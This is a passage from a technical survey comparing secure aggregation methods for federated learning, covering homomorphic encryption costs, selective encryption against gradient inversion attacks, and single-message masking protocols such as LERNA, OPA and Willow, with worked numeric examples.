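Computation remains a problem even with batching. *ESAFL* (2023) reports that its scheme encrypts about ten times as fast as BatchCrypt and a hundred times as fast as FATE, which uses Paillier without batching. Batching therefore makes encryption roughly ten times as fast. But when *QuanCrypt-FL* (2024) compared a competing system with BatchCrypt, BatchCrypt spent about nine hours on encryption with 10 clients and ten hours with 50. It also lost 20% in accuracy on ResNet-18, an image model with about 11 million parameters. *Encryption-Compatible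 Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata* (2026) uses Paillier only for short summaries of each client's data, because encrypting whole models would take too long.

Batching also makes it harder to shrink updates in other ways. Clients often save bandwidth by sending only their largest entries, but *FLASHE* (2021) points out that this does not work with batch encryption. Different clients choose different entries, so the values inside their ciphertexts no longer line up.

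### How CKKS encrypts a vector

Most recent systems use lattice schemes such as CKKS (Cheon-Kim-Kim-Song). Lattice schemes should withstand quantum computers, which could break Paillier. CKKS works like the toy scheme in the first section but calculates with polynomials instead of single numbers, so one ciphertext can hold thousands of entries.

To see how, take polynomials with two coefficients, calculate modulo 1,000 and replace X² with −1 wherever it appears. The secret key is s = 1 − X. A client wants to encrypt the entries 5 and 2:

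1. It multiplies the entries by a scale, say 50, and uses them as coefficients, which gives 250 + 100X.
2. It picks a random polynomial a, say 214 + 631X, and multiplies it by the key, which gives 845 + 417X.
3. It subtracts this product from the scaled message and adds a small error, say 2 − X. The result is 407 + 682X.
4. It sends this polynomial together with a.

The key holder multiplies a by s again, adds the product to the first polynomial and gets 252 + 99X. Dividing by 50 gives 5.04 and 1.98, approximately 5 and 2. To aggregate, the server adds the clients' polynomials coefficient by coefficient, which adds their entries and their errors.

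A client that does not know the secret key can encrypt with a public key, which is an encryption of zero. The client multiplies both parts of the public key by a small random polynomial, adds fresh errors, and adds its scaled message to the first part.

CKKS results are approximate, but a large enough scale makes the error negligible. Jin and colleagues found that a small image model's accuracy did not change with scales of 33 bits or more, but fell by up to 1.85% with a 14-bit scale.

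### From ring dimension to bytes per entry

The number of coefficients in each polynomial, N, is called the ring dimension. With a modulus q, a ciphertext consists of two polynomials and takes

2 · N · log2 q bits.

*Privacy-Enhanced Zero-Order Federated Learning via xMK-CKKS over Wireless Channels* (2026) uses N = 4,096 and a 109-bit modulus, so a ciphertext takes 2 · 4,096 · 109 / 8 = 111,616 bytes, or 109 KB. The number of bytes per entry depends on how many entries share a ciphertext.

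| What a ciphertext holds | Entries | Bytes per entry | Factor for 16-bit entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single entry | 1 | 111,616 | 55,808 |
| One entry per two coefficients | 2,048 | 54.5 | 27.3 |
| One entry per coefficient | 4,096 | 27.3 | 13.6 |
| One entry per coefficient, with only one polynomial sent | 4,096 | 13.6 | 6.8 |

The wireless system is an example of the case in the top row. Its plaintext is a single 8-byte number, which encryption makes about 13,600 times as large. The usual CKKS encoding needs two coefficients per entry because it also allows ciphertexts to be multiplied entry by entry. For sums alone, a client can put an entry in every coefficient, as in the toy example.

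Clients can send just one polynomial if they encrypt with secret keys. The other polynomial, a, is random and does not have to stay secret, so all clients can derive it from a shared seed, as Morona-Mínguez and colleagues do. With public-key encryption, both polynomials depend on the client's own randomness, so the client has to send both.

Even 13.6 bytes is about four times the 3.25 bytes of a masked entry for 1,024 clients. Most of the difference comes from the modulus, which must be large enough to hold the sum, the scale and the errors, and larger still to allow ciphertexts to be multiplied. A larger modulus also requires a larger N to stay secure. Letting the server do further arithmetic therefore adds bytes, even if the server only weights the updates.

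### Who holds the key

Someone has to decrypt the sum without being able to decrypt individual updates. The simplest solution is to give all clients the same secret key and keep it from the server. Each client uploads once, downloads the encrypted sum and decrypts it. Encryption enlarges the download by the same factor as the upload, but nobody has to send a decryption message unless the server also needs the result.

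When clients share a decryption key, a single client colluding with the server can expose every client's update, because the server has all the ciphertexts. FedML-HE uses a shared key by default and relies on a trusted key authority to distribute it. *SenseCrypt* (2025) adds a second server to its basic design to protect against colluding clients, so clients must trust the two servers instead of each other.

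Threshold keys, like the one Flamingo's committee holds, remove this weakness by splitting the secret key among m helpers. In a common version, each helper picks its own secret polynomial and publishes an encryption of zero under it. Adding these encryptions gives a public key whose secret key is the sum of the helpers' secrets. Decryption then requires every helper, while Shamir sharing allows some to be missing.

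Ordinary clients still send only one message, but decryption takes a second round. The server sends the helpers the second polynomial of each encrypted total. Each helper multiplies that polynomial by its share of the key, adds noise and returns the result. The server then adds the helpers' results to the first polynomial to recover the sum.

This makes the helpers' traffic grow in proportion to L. With N = 4,096, a 109-bit modulus and one entry per coefficient, an update with 2^20 entries takes 256 ciphertexts. Each helper receives 14.3 MB and sends back the same amount, while the unencrypted update, at 16 bits per entry, is 2.1 MB. Adding clients hardly changes the helpers' traffic, because they decrypt only the total. In Flamingo, the helpers' traffic grows with the number of clients and hardly depends on L. Designs that encrypt only a short key for each client also avoid the growth with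 L.

In a multi-key scheme, each client encrypts under its own key. The server can add the ciphertexts, but it needs a decryption share from every client to read the total. No group of helpers can decrypt an honest client's update without that client. But every client has to stay for a second round, and decryption fails if any client leaves after uploading its ciphertext. The wireless system just described uses such a scheme, and each device sends four polynomials per ciphertext: one for its public key, two for the encrypted value and one for its decryption share.

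| Arrangement | The server must not collude with | Rounds | Decryption traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | any client | 1 | None, if the clients keep the result |
| Threshold keys | enough helpers to decrypt | 2 | One polynomial per ciphertext from each helper |
| Multi-key | all but one of the clients | 2 | One polynomial per ciphertext from each client |

With threshold or multi-key decryption, the messages can also leak the key. The decrypted polynomial contains the sum of all the encryption errors, and an attacker who learns those errors can work out the secret key with linear algebra. The standard defence is for helpers to add "smudging" noise that hides the errors. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues cite a recommendation to make its variance 2^128 times that of the errors. This adds about 64 bits to every coefficient and can double the amount of data. In the example with 2^20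 entries, each helper would send and receive another 8.4 MB.

Their own protocol avoids most of this noise. Each client encrypts under its own secret key, remembers the errors it added and subtracts them during decryption, so fresh errors of ordinary size are enough. For 64 clients, 16-bit entries and the usual error sizes, their formula gives a modulus of about 35 bits if the sum must be correct to the nearest whole number. A client would upload 4.4 bytes per entry and send a decryption share of the same size, compared with 2.75 bytes for a masked entry.

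The saving depends on every client being present. During set-up, the clients adjust their keys with random polynomials that add up to zero, so the total is unreadable if even one client is missing. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues suggest repeating the set-up for every aggregation if participation varies. That would let different clients take part each time, but it would not help when one drops out midway, so the protocol suits hospitals with reliable connections better than phones.

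### Hyb-Agg and the one-shot claim

Hyb-Agg avoids a second round by combining multi-key encryption with pairwise masks. Each client computes its decryption share as soon as it encrypts its update. The server could decrypt the update if it received both the ciphertext and the unmasked share, so the client adds pairwise masks to the share before uploading it with the first polynomial of the ciphertext. When the server adds up all the messages, the masks cancel and the sum of the updates remains.

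Emmaka and Tran's "one-shot" claim covers only this upload. Every client must also download all the other clients' public keys during key set-up, and a single dropout still blocks the sum. Although a client's upload does not depend on the number of clients, its computation does, because the client must expand a full-length mask for each of the others, as in the original pairwise-mask protocol.

It is not clear what the encryption adds. The server can add the two parts of a client's message to get the scaled update plus the pairwise masks and a small error. A client in the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues sends much the same thing without encrypting it. So the privacy of an update depends on the masks, and the encryption makes the message longer.

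Hyb-Agg is fast for short vectors. Emmaka and Tran simulated 50 clients on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, with a vector of 8,192 entries per client. A client needed 0.43 seconds and uploaded 787 KB, or 96 bytes per entry.

### What full encryption costs

FedML-HE provides the most detailed measurements for large models. In 2023, Jin and colleagues used CKKS to aggregate models from three clients, with 4,096 entries per ciphertext. Each ciphertext took 266 KB, or about 66 bytes per entry. They also measured the overhead of encrypting only part of a Vision Transformer, an image model with 86 million parameters.

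| Share encrypted | Size of one client's update | Expansion factor | Time | Time compared with no encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 329.62 MB | 1.00 | 17.7 s | 1.00 |
| 10% | 844.49 MB | 2.56 | 30.9 s | 1.74 |
| 30% | 1.83 GB | 5.69 | 50.3 s | 2.83 |
| 50% | 2.83 GB | 8.81 | 70.2 s | 3.96 |
| 100% | 5.35 GB | 16.62 | 112.5 s | 6.34 |

On slow connections, the size of the encrypted update matters more than the computing time. At 15.6 MB/s, the speed Jin and colleagues used for traffic between the western United States and northern Europe, the plain update would take 21 seconds to send and the encrypted one almost six minutes.

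The expansion factor was close to 16.6 for most models with more than a million parameters. It was 241 for a model with 101 parameters, because even that model needed a whole ciphertext. For Llama 2, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, the update grew from 13.5 GB to 417 GB, a factor of 31. The factor is higher because the plain model uses two bytes per parameter instead of four.

Later measurements confirm that the cost depends mostly on how much the clients encrypt. *Understanding the Resource Cost of Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Quantum Federated Learning* (2026) used CKKS to encrypt models that include simulated quantum circuits, and found that most of the added time came from aggregation on the server. It concludes that the overhead is still too high for most real-world applications, especially in the cross-device setting. At 96 bytes per entry, Hyb-Agg would make the Vision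 Transformer's update 8.3 GB, even larger than in FedML-HE.

At the other extreme, *FedHENet* (2026) needs only one training iteration, in which each client sends a matrix instead of a full model. Encryption made the matrix 2.25 times as large and took 840 milliseconds per client, less than 5% of the total time. The total overhead of full encryption can therefore be low if clients send little data and send it only once.

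### Encrypting only part of the update

Jin and colleagues propose reducing the overhead by encrypting only the entries that reveal most about the training data. Before training, each client estimates how sensitive each entry of its gradient is to the labels in its data. The clients encrypt these estimates, the server combines them, and the clients decrypt the result and agree on a list of the most sensitive entries. During training, they encrypt the listed entries and send the rest unencrypted.

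They tested this against attacks that reconstruct training data from gradients. On LeNet, a small image model, encrypting the most sensitive 10% of entries stopped the attack, while encrypting randomly chosen entries offered protection only once 42.5% were encrypted. On BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, encrypting the most sensitive 30% worked better than encrypting a random 75%. They recommend encrypting the most sensitive 30% along with the first and last layers.

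Selective encryption lets the server read most of each client's update, so it gives up the guarantee that the server learns only the sum. The remaining evidence for privacy is that certain attacks failed. Jin and colleagues also offer a formal privacy argument, but it assumes that clients add random noise to every unencrypted entry, which is optional in their system.

Two papers from 2025 examined how much protection remains when clients encrypt only some entries of an update. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with FedML-HE, compared ways of choosing those entries. It measured how much clients had to encrypt before reconstructed images looked clearly different from the originals, or before the ROUGE-1 score of reconstructed text fell to 20% or less.

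| Attack | Model and data | Most sensitive entries, as in FedML-HE | Largest gradient entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients | Two small image models | 30% | 20% |
| LAMP | BERT, CoLA | Not reached in the tested range | 40% |
| LAMP | GPT-2, CoLA | Not reached in the tested range | 10% |
| LAMP | GPT-2, SST-2 | 60% | 10% |
| DAGER | GPT-2, both datasets | 0.2–0.5% | 1% |

FedML-HE's selection rule failed in some of the language-model tests, even when well over the recommended 30% of entries were encrypted. It was also slow, and even an approximate version took almost an hour for BERT. Choosing the largest gradient entries worked better against most of the attacks and required no extra computation. When only GPT-2's attention layers were encrypted, 23% of the entries, the LAMP attack still recovered text with a ROUGE-1 score of 71%.

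These tests used gradients from a single training example, which is the easiest case for an attacker, so clients with larger batches may need less encryption. But Gu and colleagues tried only 5 to 10 text sequences per dataset, and the results varied a lot between them. They found no selection rule that was best against every attack. The tests also predate newer attacks such as TIGER.

Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, looked for a guarantee that would hold against any attack. If a client encrypts a share z of its entries and adds noise with variance σ² to the others, the attacker's expected squared error is at least

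d / (L(1 − z)·G/σ² + λ).

Here d is the number of values in a training example, such as the pixels of an image. G measures how much the unencrypted entries change when the example changes, and λ depends on how the training data are distributed.

The formula supports encrypting the most sensitive entries, since this lowers G. But without noise, σ² is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Huang and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10^−6 had little effect on training, while 10^−3 slowed it noticeably.

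The guarantee also weakens as models grow, because it depends on the number of unencrypted entries, L(1 − z), rather than their share. ResNet-18 has 127 times as many parameters as LeNet, so its clients would have to encrypt more than 99% of the entries to leave no more exposed than LeNet does without any encryption. For ResNet-18 and another image model, MobileNetV3, the guaranteed error stayed low until clients encrypted about 90% of the entries. The theory therefore offers little assurance for larger models at the shares that make selective encryption attractive, although this does not prove that an attack would succeed.

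*SelectiveShield* (2025) encrypts the critical entries and adds differential-privacy noise to the rest, so that no part of the update is left exposed. The noise may reduce accuracy. Clients with different data also consider different entries critical, but they need to agree on a common set so that their packed ciphertexts line up.

Even the lowest-overhead setting measured in FedML-HE sends more data than masking. Encrypting 10% of 32-bit entries makes the update 2.56 times as large. Masking all of them makes it 1.31 times as large with 1,024 clients, not counting keys and shares. To keep the update as small as with masking, clients could encrypt only about 2% of their entries. Selective encryption therefore makes sense mainly where clients cannot stay for several rounds and the operator can accept that the server reads most of each update.

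## The case for a single client message: masks whose keys add up

Some masking protocols also let ordinary clients leave after one message, but unlike selective encryption, they protect every entry of the update. As in ACORN, each client expands a short key into a mask as long as its update. Adding these masks gives the same result as adding the keys and expanding the sum, so a helper committee can handle the short keys while the server adds the long vectors.

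The biggest advantage is that clients never wait for one another. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a server that ten suitable clients contact every second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes almost 17 minutes, and some of the first clients may have gone offline by the end. Pairwise masks require this wait because a client cannot mask its update until it has neighbours. Flamingo avoids it by fixing in advance which clients take part in each aggregation, but many of those clients must then be online at the right time. With key-homomorphic masks, a client can upload its update whenever it is ready. As with homomorphic encryption, the server has nothing to repair if a client drops out.

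### The residual attack

The server needs helpers because of the residual attack. If it could compute sums from the clients' messages alone, it could compute the sum with and without one client's message and subtract to get that client's input. For example, if clients A, B and C have inputs 5, 7 and 2, the server would get 14 from all three messages and 12 from those of A and B, so C's input must be 2. The clients cannot prevent this because they leave after sending their messages.

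Stronger encryption would not help, because the server only runs the intended computation more than once, without breaking any encryption. Bell-Clark and colleagues note that even program obfuscation, a technique for hiding how software works that takes a great deal of computation, would still let a server use different combinations of the clients' contributions.

Hyb-Agg avoids the attack only because it does not tolerate dropouts. A protocol that tolerates them has to keep some information from the server and give it to another party, which helps the server recover the sum for only one set of clients per aggregation. That party can be a helper committee or a second server, as long as it does not collude with the first server.

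### Masks from a short key

The next example shows how the helpers can avoid handling long vectors. Clients A and B each have a three-entry update and calculate modulo 1,000. Everyone knows the numbers 377, 814 and 549. Each client picks a secret key and multiplies it by each of these numbers to get the three entries of its mask.

| | Key | Update | Mask | Masked update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 6 | 5, 1, 3 | 262, 884, 294 | 267, 885, 297 |
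| Client B | 9 | 7, 4, 2 | 393, 326, 941 | 400, 330, 943 |
| Sum modulo 1,000 | 15 | 12, 5, 5 | 655, 210, 235 | 667, 215, 240 |

The server adds the masked updates and gets 667, 215 and 240. Once the helpers tell it that the keys add up to 15, it multiplies 15 by the public numbers to get 655, 210 and 235. It subtracts these and is left with 12, 5 and 5, the sum of the updates. The helpers would still supply only one number if the updates had a million entries.

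The helpers do not need to know the individual keys either. Each helper adds up its Shamir shares of the keys, and the server uses these totals to recover only the sum of the keys. The server cannot work out A's key from the sum of 15, because for every possible key of A there is a key of B that gives the same sum.

This toy version is not secure. If the server guesses correctly that A's first entry is 5, it can work out that the first mask value is 262, solve 377·s = 262 modulo 1,000 to find the key 6, and read the other two entries. Real schemes use keys made of a thousand or more large numbers, and they make the equations slightly inexact so that nobody can solve them this way.

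### Where the rounding error enters

One way to make the equations inexact is to round the masks. Suppose both clients drop the last digit of every mask value and continue modulo 100. A's mask becomes 26, 88, 29 and B's becomes 39, 32, 94. These add up to 65, 20, 23, but the rounded mask for the summed key is 65, 21, 23. The middle value differs by one because the clients dropped a 4 and a 6, which add up to 10 and would have carried a 1 into the next digit.

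In the full scheme, client i sends

z_i = Δ·x_i + ⌊(p/q)·A·s_i⌋ mod p.

The key s_i is a list of λ random numbers below q. A is a public table of random numbers with L rows and λ columns, so A·s_i has one number for each entry of the update. Multiplying these numbers by p/q and rounding down reduces them to numbers below p. Security depends on the difficulty of "learning with rounding", a lattice problem with no known efficient solution, even on a quantum computer.

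The server adds the masked updates of n clients and subtracts the mask for the summed key, which leaves

Δ·(x_1 + … + x_n) − e mod p,

where every entry of e is between 0 and n − 1. The factor Δ keeps this error from spoiling the sum. In the toy example, let Δ be 2. A sends 36, 90, 35 and B sends 53, 40, 98. After removing the mask, the server has 24, 9 and 10. It divides by 2 to get 12, 4.5 and 5, and rounds up to the correct sum of 12, 5 and 5.

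The error is always smaller than n, so Δ = n is large enough if rounding is the only source of error. With 1,024 clients and 16-bit entries, each client sends 36 bits per entry instead of the 26 that pairwise masks need. Actual protocols often use more bits because they add noise for security.

ACORN's clients still exchange pairwise seeds, but LERNA, OPA and Willow combine key-homomorphic masks with a committee so that ordinary clients can leave after uploading.

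### LERNA: one key for many aggregations

*LERNA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is designed for large groups of fairly powerful devices that report repeatedly, such as payment terminals and weather stations. During a one-time set-up, each client picks a key and shares it with a fixed committee. In later aggregations, each client sends only its masked update. Each aggregation uses a new public table, so the same key never produces the same mask twice.

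Because clients reuse their keys, the server must not learn even the sum of the keys. Otherwise, it could carry out the residual attack over two iterations. Suppose it learned that the keys of A, B and C add up to 19, and in the next iteration, after C had dropped out, that the keys of A and B add up to 15. It could then work out that C's key is 4 and remove the mask from all of C's past and future updates.

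LERNA's helpers therefore keep their key shares from the server. Each helper adds up its shares of the participating clients' keys, expands the total into a mask, adds noise and sends the noisy mask to the server. The server combines these replies into the mask of the summed keys. The keys stay secret, but every helper has to send a vector with L entries.

Combining the replies can also magnify their rounding errors. With ordinary Shamir shares, the server multiplies each reply by a coefficient, which can be very large when there are many helpers. LERNA uses a form of secret sharing in which the server only adds or subtracts. For example, a client could split 12 into 5 + 7, then give the 5 to each of two helpers and the 7 to each of two others. The server can then recover the 12 by adding the replies of one helper from each pair. LERNA combines many such splits and copies at random, which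 requires a large committee, with 16,384 members in the benchmarks.

Li and colleagues measured communication with 20,000 clients and 50,000 entries of 64 bits each.

| | Ordinary client | Committee member |
|---|---|---|
| One-time set-up | 2.00 GB | 4.44 GB |
| Each aggregation | 0.91 MB | 1.82 MB |

The set-up requires a lot of communication because each client sends every helper a share of about 122 KB, which adds up to about 40 TB that the server has to relay. The masked updates are much smaller, at 145 bits per entry and an expansion factor of 2.3. Of these bits, 64 hold the entry, about 14 prevent overflow, and the rest leave room for the rounding errors and the helpers' noise.

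Helpers send twice as much as ordinary clients because each uploads its own masked update and a mask of the same length. The 16,384 masks total about 15 GB per aggregation, nearly as much as the 18 GB of masked updates from all 20,000 clients. Up to four in five clients are also helpers in this example, so few can leave after one message.

LERNA's advantage over SecAgg+ is that it needs less computation. Its server reconstructs one mask instead of a secret for every client, which made the server more than 100 times as fast in tests with 400 to 3,200 clients and vectors of 10,000 entries. With 80,000 clients, a LERNA helper needed about 22 seconds for set-up and 0.5 seconds per aggregation, while a SecAgg+ client needed at least 1.2 seconds per aggregation. The helper's total computation is therefore lower than the SecAgg+ client's after about 32 aggregations.

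### OPA: a fresh key and a changing committee

OPA (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, CRYPTO 2025) avoids LERNA's set-up by giving each client a new key for every aggregation. The server can safely learn the sum of the keys because it can't combine that sum with one from another aggregation to isolate a client's key. Each helper adds up its key shares and sends the server the result, which is short however long the updates are.

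The helpers do not have to store anything between aggregations, so a new committee can take over each time. The server's opening message tells clients who the current helpers are, but clients still need a trustworthy source for the helpers' public keys.

OPA prevents the residual attack by allowing each helper to answer only once per aggregation. The encrypted shares include the iteration number, so the server cannot pass them off as new ones later. But a malicious server could still ask different helpers about different sets of clients. Let t be the number of helpers that collude with the server, and r the number of answers it needs to recover a sum of keys. To obtain two sums, the server needs r − t honest answers for each. Only m − t helpers are honest, so the attack fails if

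2(r − t) > m − t, or r > (m + t)/2.

The benchmarks use 50 helpers and require answers from 34 of them for each sum. If 10 helpers collude with the server, the server still needs 24 honest answers per sum. Two sums would therefore require 48 honest answers, but there are only 40 honest helpers.

The client uploads the masked update and the key shares. In the benchmarks, a masked entry takes 53 bits and each number in the key takes 128 bits. Packing hides 16 of these numbers in one polynomial. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou count 64 packed shares per helper, which fits a key of 1,024 numbers, but they give the key length as 2,048, which would require 128 shares. The client therefore sends the committee either 51 or 102 KB of shares, before encryption, regardless of the length of its update.

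With 1,000 clients, each helper receives 1 or 2 MB and sends back 1 or 2 KB. The server relays 51 or 102 MB in total. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou also describe a variant with larger committees in which each helper serves only about log n clients, so its load grows much more slowly.

### When LERNA's set-up pays off

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou compare the two protocols with 20,000 clients and 50,000 entries. OPA requires each client to send 2.36 MB per iteration, while LERNA requires 0.91 MB after the 2 GB set-up. The difference of 1.45 MB per iteration makes up for the set-up after

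2,000 MB / (2.36 MB − 0.91 MB) ≈ 1,380 iterations.

This agrees with their statement that LERNA becomes more efficient after more than 1,300 iterations. A training run of 10,000 iterations would be long enough only if the same clients took part in at least 1,380 of them. A phone that the server rarely selects would never take part in enough iterations to make up for the set-up. LERNA's committee also has to stay available throughout.

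The break-even point depends heavily on the 2.36 MB figure, which is hard to reconcile with OPA's own formula for upload size, L + 64m numbers. With 50,000 entries and 50 helpers, that is 53,200 numbers, so the shares add only 6.4% to the masked update. If OPA's upload were 6.4% larger than LERNA's 0.91 MB, the difference would be 0.06 MB, and LERNA would need about 34,000 iterations before it sent less data overall. The parameters in OPA's benchmarks are too small for LERNA's 64-bit entries, so a fair comparison would need new measurements. The available figures therefore support OPA for short runs and changing groups of clients, but do not establish a precise break-even point.

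### Willow: encrypting the key to the committee

OPA's clients send a separate set of shares to every helper. In Willow, a client encrypts its key once, under the whole committee's public key, and sends the encrypted key with its masked update. The server adds up the masked updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The helpers then decrypt only the sum of the keys.

The committee shares its private key much as in threshold homomorphic encryption, where the helpers' traffic grew with L because they decrypted the entire sum. Here the helpers decrypt only a key of a few thousand numbers, however long the updates are. They still have to add smudging noise, but it affects only this short ciphertext. Bell-Clark and colleagues report 124 KB of communication per helper for every vector length they tested.

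Willow's masks use small random errors instead of rounding. A masked update has the form

c = a·k + t·e + x,

where a is public, k is the client's key, e is a small error and x is the update. Here t is a fixed number larger than any entry of the sum. The server adds the masked updates, removes the mask for the summed key and reduces the result modulo t, which eliminates the errors. For example, let t be 20, the inputs 5 and 7, and the errors 2 and −1. Without the masks, the server has 5 + 40 + 7 − 20 = 32, which is 12 modulo 20.

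The keys are small random numbers, so they take less space when encrypted than keys drawn uniformly from the whole range. Bell-Clark and colleagues estimate that this reduces communication by up to half. Because the server learns the sum of the keys, they also had to show that the sum does not expose individual updates. Making the keys and errors slightly larger than standard encryption would require is enough to ensure this.

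### Fixed and per-entry bytes

Willow reduces the overhead per entry by packing several entries into one polynomial coefficient, just as BatchCrypt writes numbers side by side. With 1,000 clients, the sum of 16-bit entries takes 26 bits. Sixteen such sums take 416 bits, and Willow fits them into a 429-bit coefficient. The other 13 bits are for the errors, which add less than one bit per entry.

The next table shows the resulting upload for 1,000 clients and 16-bit entries, calculated from the parameters that Bell-Clark and colleagues list. The figures exclude a proof of less than 2 KB.

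| Entries | Plain update | Masked update | Encrypted key | Total | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 2 KB | 5 KB | 46 KB | 51 KB | 26 |
| 10^5 | 200 KB | 379 KB | 61 KB | 441 KB | 2.2 |
| 10^7 | 20 MB | 33.5 MB | 0.25 MB | 33.8 MB | 1.69 |

The encrypted key makes up most of the upload when the update has a thousand entries, but less than 1% when it has ten million. The encrypted key grows somewhat from row to row because packing more entries into a coefficient requires a larger modulus, which requires a longer key for security. Once the designer fixes these parameters, the encrypted key stays the same size even if the update gets longer.

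For ten million entries, the expansion factor of 1.69 is only about 4% higher than the 1.625 that pairwise masks need for the masked vector alone. This is the best evidence that clients can send a single message without uploading much more data. The difference is much larger for short vectors. With a thousand entries, Willow needs 51 KB, while pairwise masks would need about 9 KB, made up of 3.25 KB for the masked vector and about 6 KB for keys and shares in the semi-honest example from ACORN.

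Bell-Clark and colleagues report similar totals in their benchmarks, along with the time a client needs to encrypt its update.

| Entries | Client upload | Encryption time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 53 KB | 2.7 ms |
| 10^5 | 494 KB | 8.5 ms |
| 10^7 | 38 MB | 260 ms |

These uploads lie between the totals their parameters give for 1,000 and 100,000 clients. One sentence in the 2024 text instead gives an upload of about 10 MB for ten million 16-bit numbers, for both Willow and Flamingo. That cannot be right for arbitrary updates, because the numbers take 20 MB even without protection. The 38 MB figure fits the listed parameters, so it is the better one to use.

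The encryption times do not include the proof that clients attach to protect against misbehaving participants. Generating it takes up to 1.8 seconds, but clients can do this before their update is ready.

### How much work the masks take

OPA and Willow differ more in computation than in upload size. In the version of OPA that Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou benchmarked, every mask entry requires multiplying each of the 2,048 numbers in the key by a public number. For ten million entries, that is about 20 billion multiplications of 128-bit numbers, which would take a client 20 seconds even at a billion per second. The public numbers would take up 328 GB, so the client would have to generate them piece by piece from a short seed.

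Willow replaces the table with polynomials. As in CKKS, multiplying two polynomials of N coefficients gives another with N coefficients, so N public numbers are enough to produce N mask values. Fast multiplication methods take roughly N·log2 N steps, compared with N² for multiplying every pair of coefficients. For ten million entries and 1,000 clients, Willow's public polynomials are about 33.5 MB, one ten-thousandth the size of OPA's table. Using polynomials is why a client can encrypt an update of this length in 260 milliseconds.

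The difference comes from the choice of masks, not from sharing keys with a committee. LERNA's benchmarks use polynomials, and Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou describe a polynomial version of OPA. Mehmood and colleagues nevertheless cite OPA's heavy computation as a reason for developing DisAgg.

OPA's headline timings come from a test in which each client contributes a single number, so they are of little use for predicting performance on long updates. With 1,000 clients, OPA took 0.31 seconds on the server and 39 milliseconds on the client. SecAgg+ took 10.1 seconds and 146 milliseconds, and the original pairwise-mask protocol took 71.3 seconds and 5.7 seconds. The simulated network had a base delay of at most 100 microseconds, far less than a phone's connection, so these results also underestimate how much time clients save by skipping rounds. In a test with 1,000 entries, OPA's server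 was still much faster than the other protocols' servers, but Flamingo's clients were faster than OPA's when there were few clients.

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou also built a version of OPA whose masks add up without rounding errors. A client needs about 1.6 seconds to process a single number with this version, compared with 0.03 seconds with the lattice version. The helpers' work also grows with L, so this version suits only very short vectors.

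Practical masks of this kind can also be built without lattices. In *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, Bitzer, Egger and colleagues (2026) use the same general approach with a committee but rely on the difficulty of solving linear equations when some of the results are wrong. An operator could switch to such a scheme if someone found a weakness in lattice cryptography.

### What the committee has to provide

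An ordinary client can leave after one message under all three protocols, but the helpers have to answer after the uploads end.

| | LERNA | OPA | Willow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds per aggregation, semi-honest | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Committee in the benchmarks | 16,384 | 50 | 100 |
| Client's message to the helpers | Key shares, once | Key shares, every time | One encrypted key, every time |
| Helper's reply grows with L | Yes | No | No |
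| Committee set-up | Shares of every client's key | None | One joint encryption key |

Willow needs one round for the helpers to decrypt the summed key and another for the remaining helpers to give the server the private key shares of those that dropped out. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou argue that this makes it unclear how the same committee could serve many iterations without a new set-up. Bell-Clark and colleagues say the committee can reuse its key. One exposed share is not enough to decrypt anything, because the full private key is the sum of all the helpers' keys. But more shares may become public with each aggregation, so a committee with frequent dropouts would have to renew its key from time to time.

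Willow makes it easiest for new clients to contribute. A new client needs only the committee's public key, which it can download once and reuse. It does not have to register before training begins, as in Flamingo, or share a key with thousands of helpers, as in LERNA. However, to protect against a malicious server, Willow needs an additional committee that checks the aggregation. This requirement is the starting point for *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026).

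The main risk is that the server colludes with enough helpers to recover individual keys and read every update. OPA requires that fewer than a third of the helpers be corrupt or offline, while Willow requires an honest majority. If 1% of all clients are corrupt and 1% of the helpers drop out, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou calculate at most a 0.005% chance that a random committee of 50 fails to meet OPA's requirement. If 10% of clients are corrupt, their formula gives an upper limit of 0.7%. The true probabilities are much lower, but an operator who wanted the formula to guarantee 0.005% again would need about 100 helpers.

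Doubling the size of the committee would double the number of key shares that each OPA client uploads. In Willow, the client sends one encrypted key whatever the committee's size, so the operator can enlarge the committee with almost no effect on ordinary clients. The operator can also replace the committee with a second server. Because that server handles only keys, it needs far less bandwidth and computing power than the first, which may make it easier to find an independent organisation willing to run it.

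## The case for sharing the update itself among helpers

OPA and Willow keep their helpers' work small, but clients and the server must compute masks as long as the update. Each client can avoid masks by splitting its update into secret shares and sending one to each helper. Each helper adds up the shares it receives, and the server reconstructs the sum of the updates from the helpers' totals.

The best argument for this design is that it needs only additions and multiplications modulo a prime. It uses no lattice masks, so it avoids their large tables and rounding errors. If a client drops out before sending its shares, the helpers leave it out and the server has no mask to recover. The server reconstructs a single vector, so its computation barely depends on the number of clients.

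The shares also hide an update from a limited group of colluding helpers, even if those helpers have unlimited computing power. The protection against the server is weaker because the server relays every share and could reconstruct the updates if it broke the shares' encryption.

### Packing entries into shares

Without packing, a client would have to upload one full-length vector for each helper.

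Suppose client A has the entries 5 and 2, client B has 7 and 4, and both calculate modulo 17. Each client uses its entries as the first two coefficients of a polynomial and picks the third at random, which gives 1 for A and 2 for B. Each client then sends its polynomial's values at X = 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four helpers, one value to each helper.

| | Polynomial | Helper 1 | Helper 2 | Helper 3 | Helper 4 |
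|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 5 + 2X + X² | 8 | 13 | 3 | 12 |
| Client B | 7 + 4X + 2X² | 13 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum modulo 17 | 12 + 6X + 3X² | 4 | 2 | 6 | 16 |

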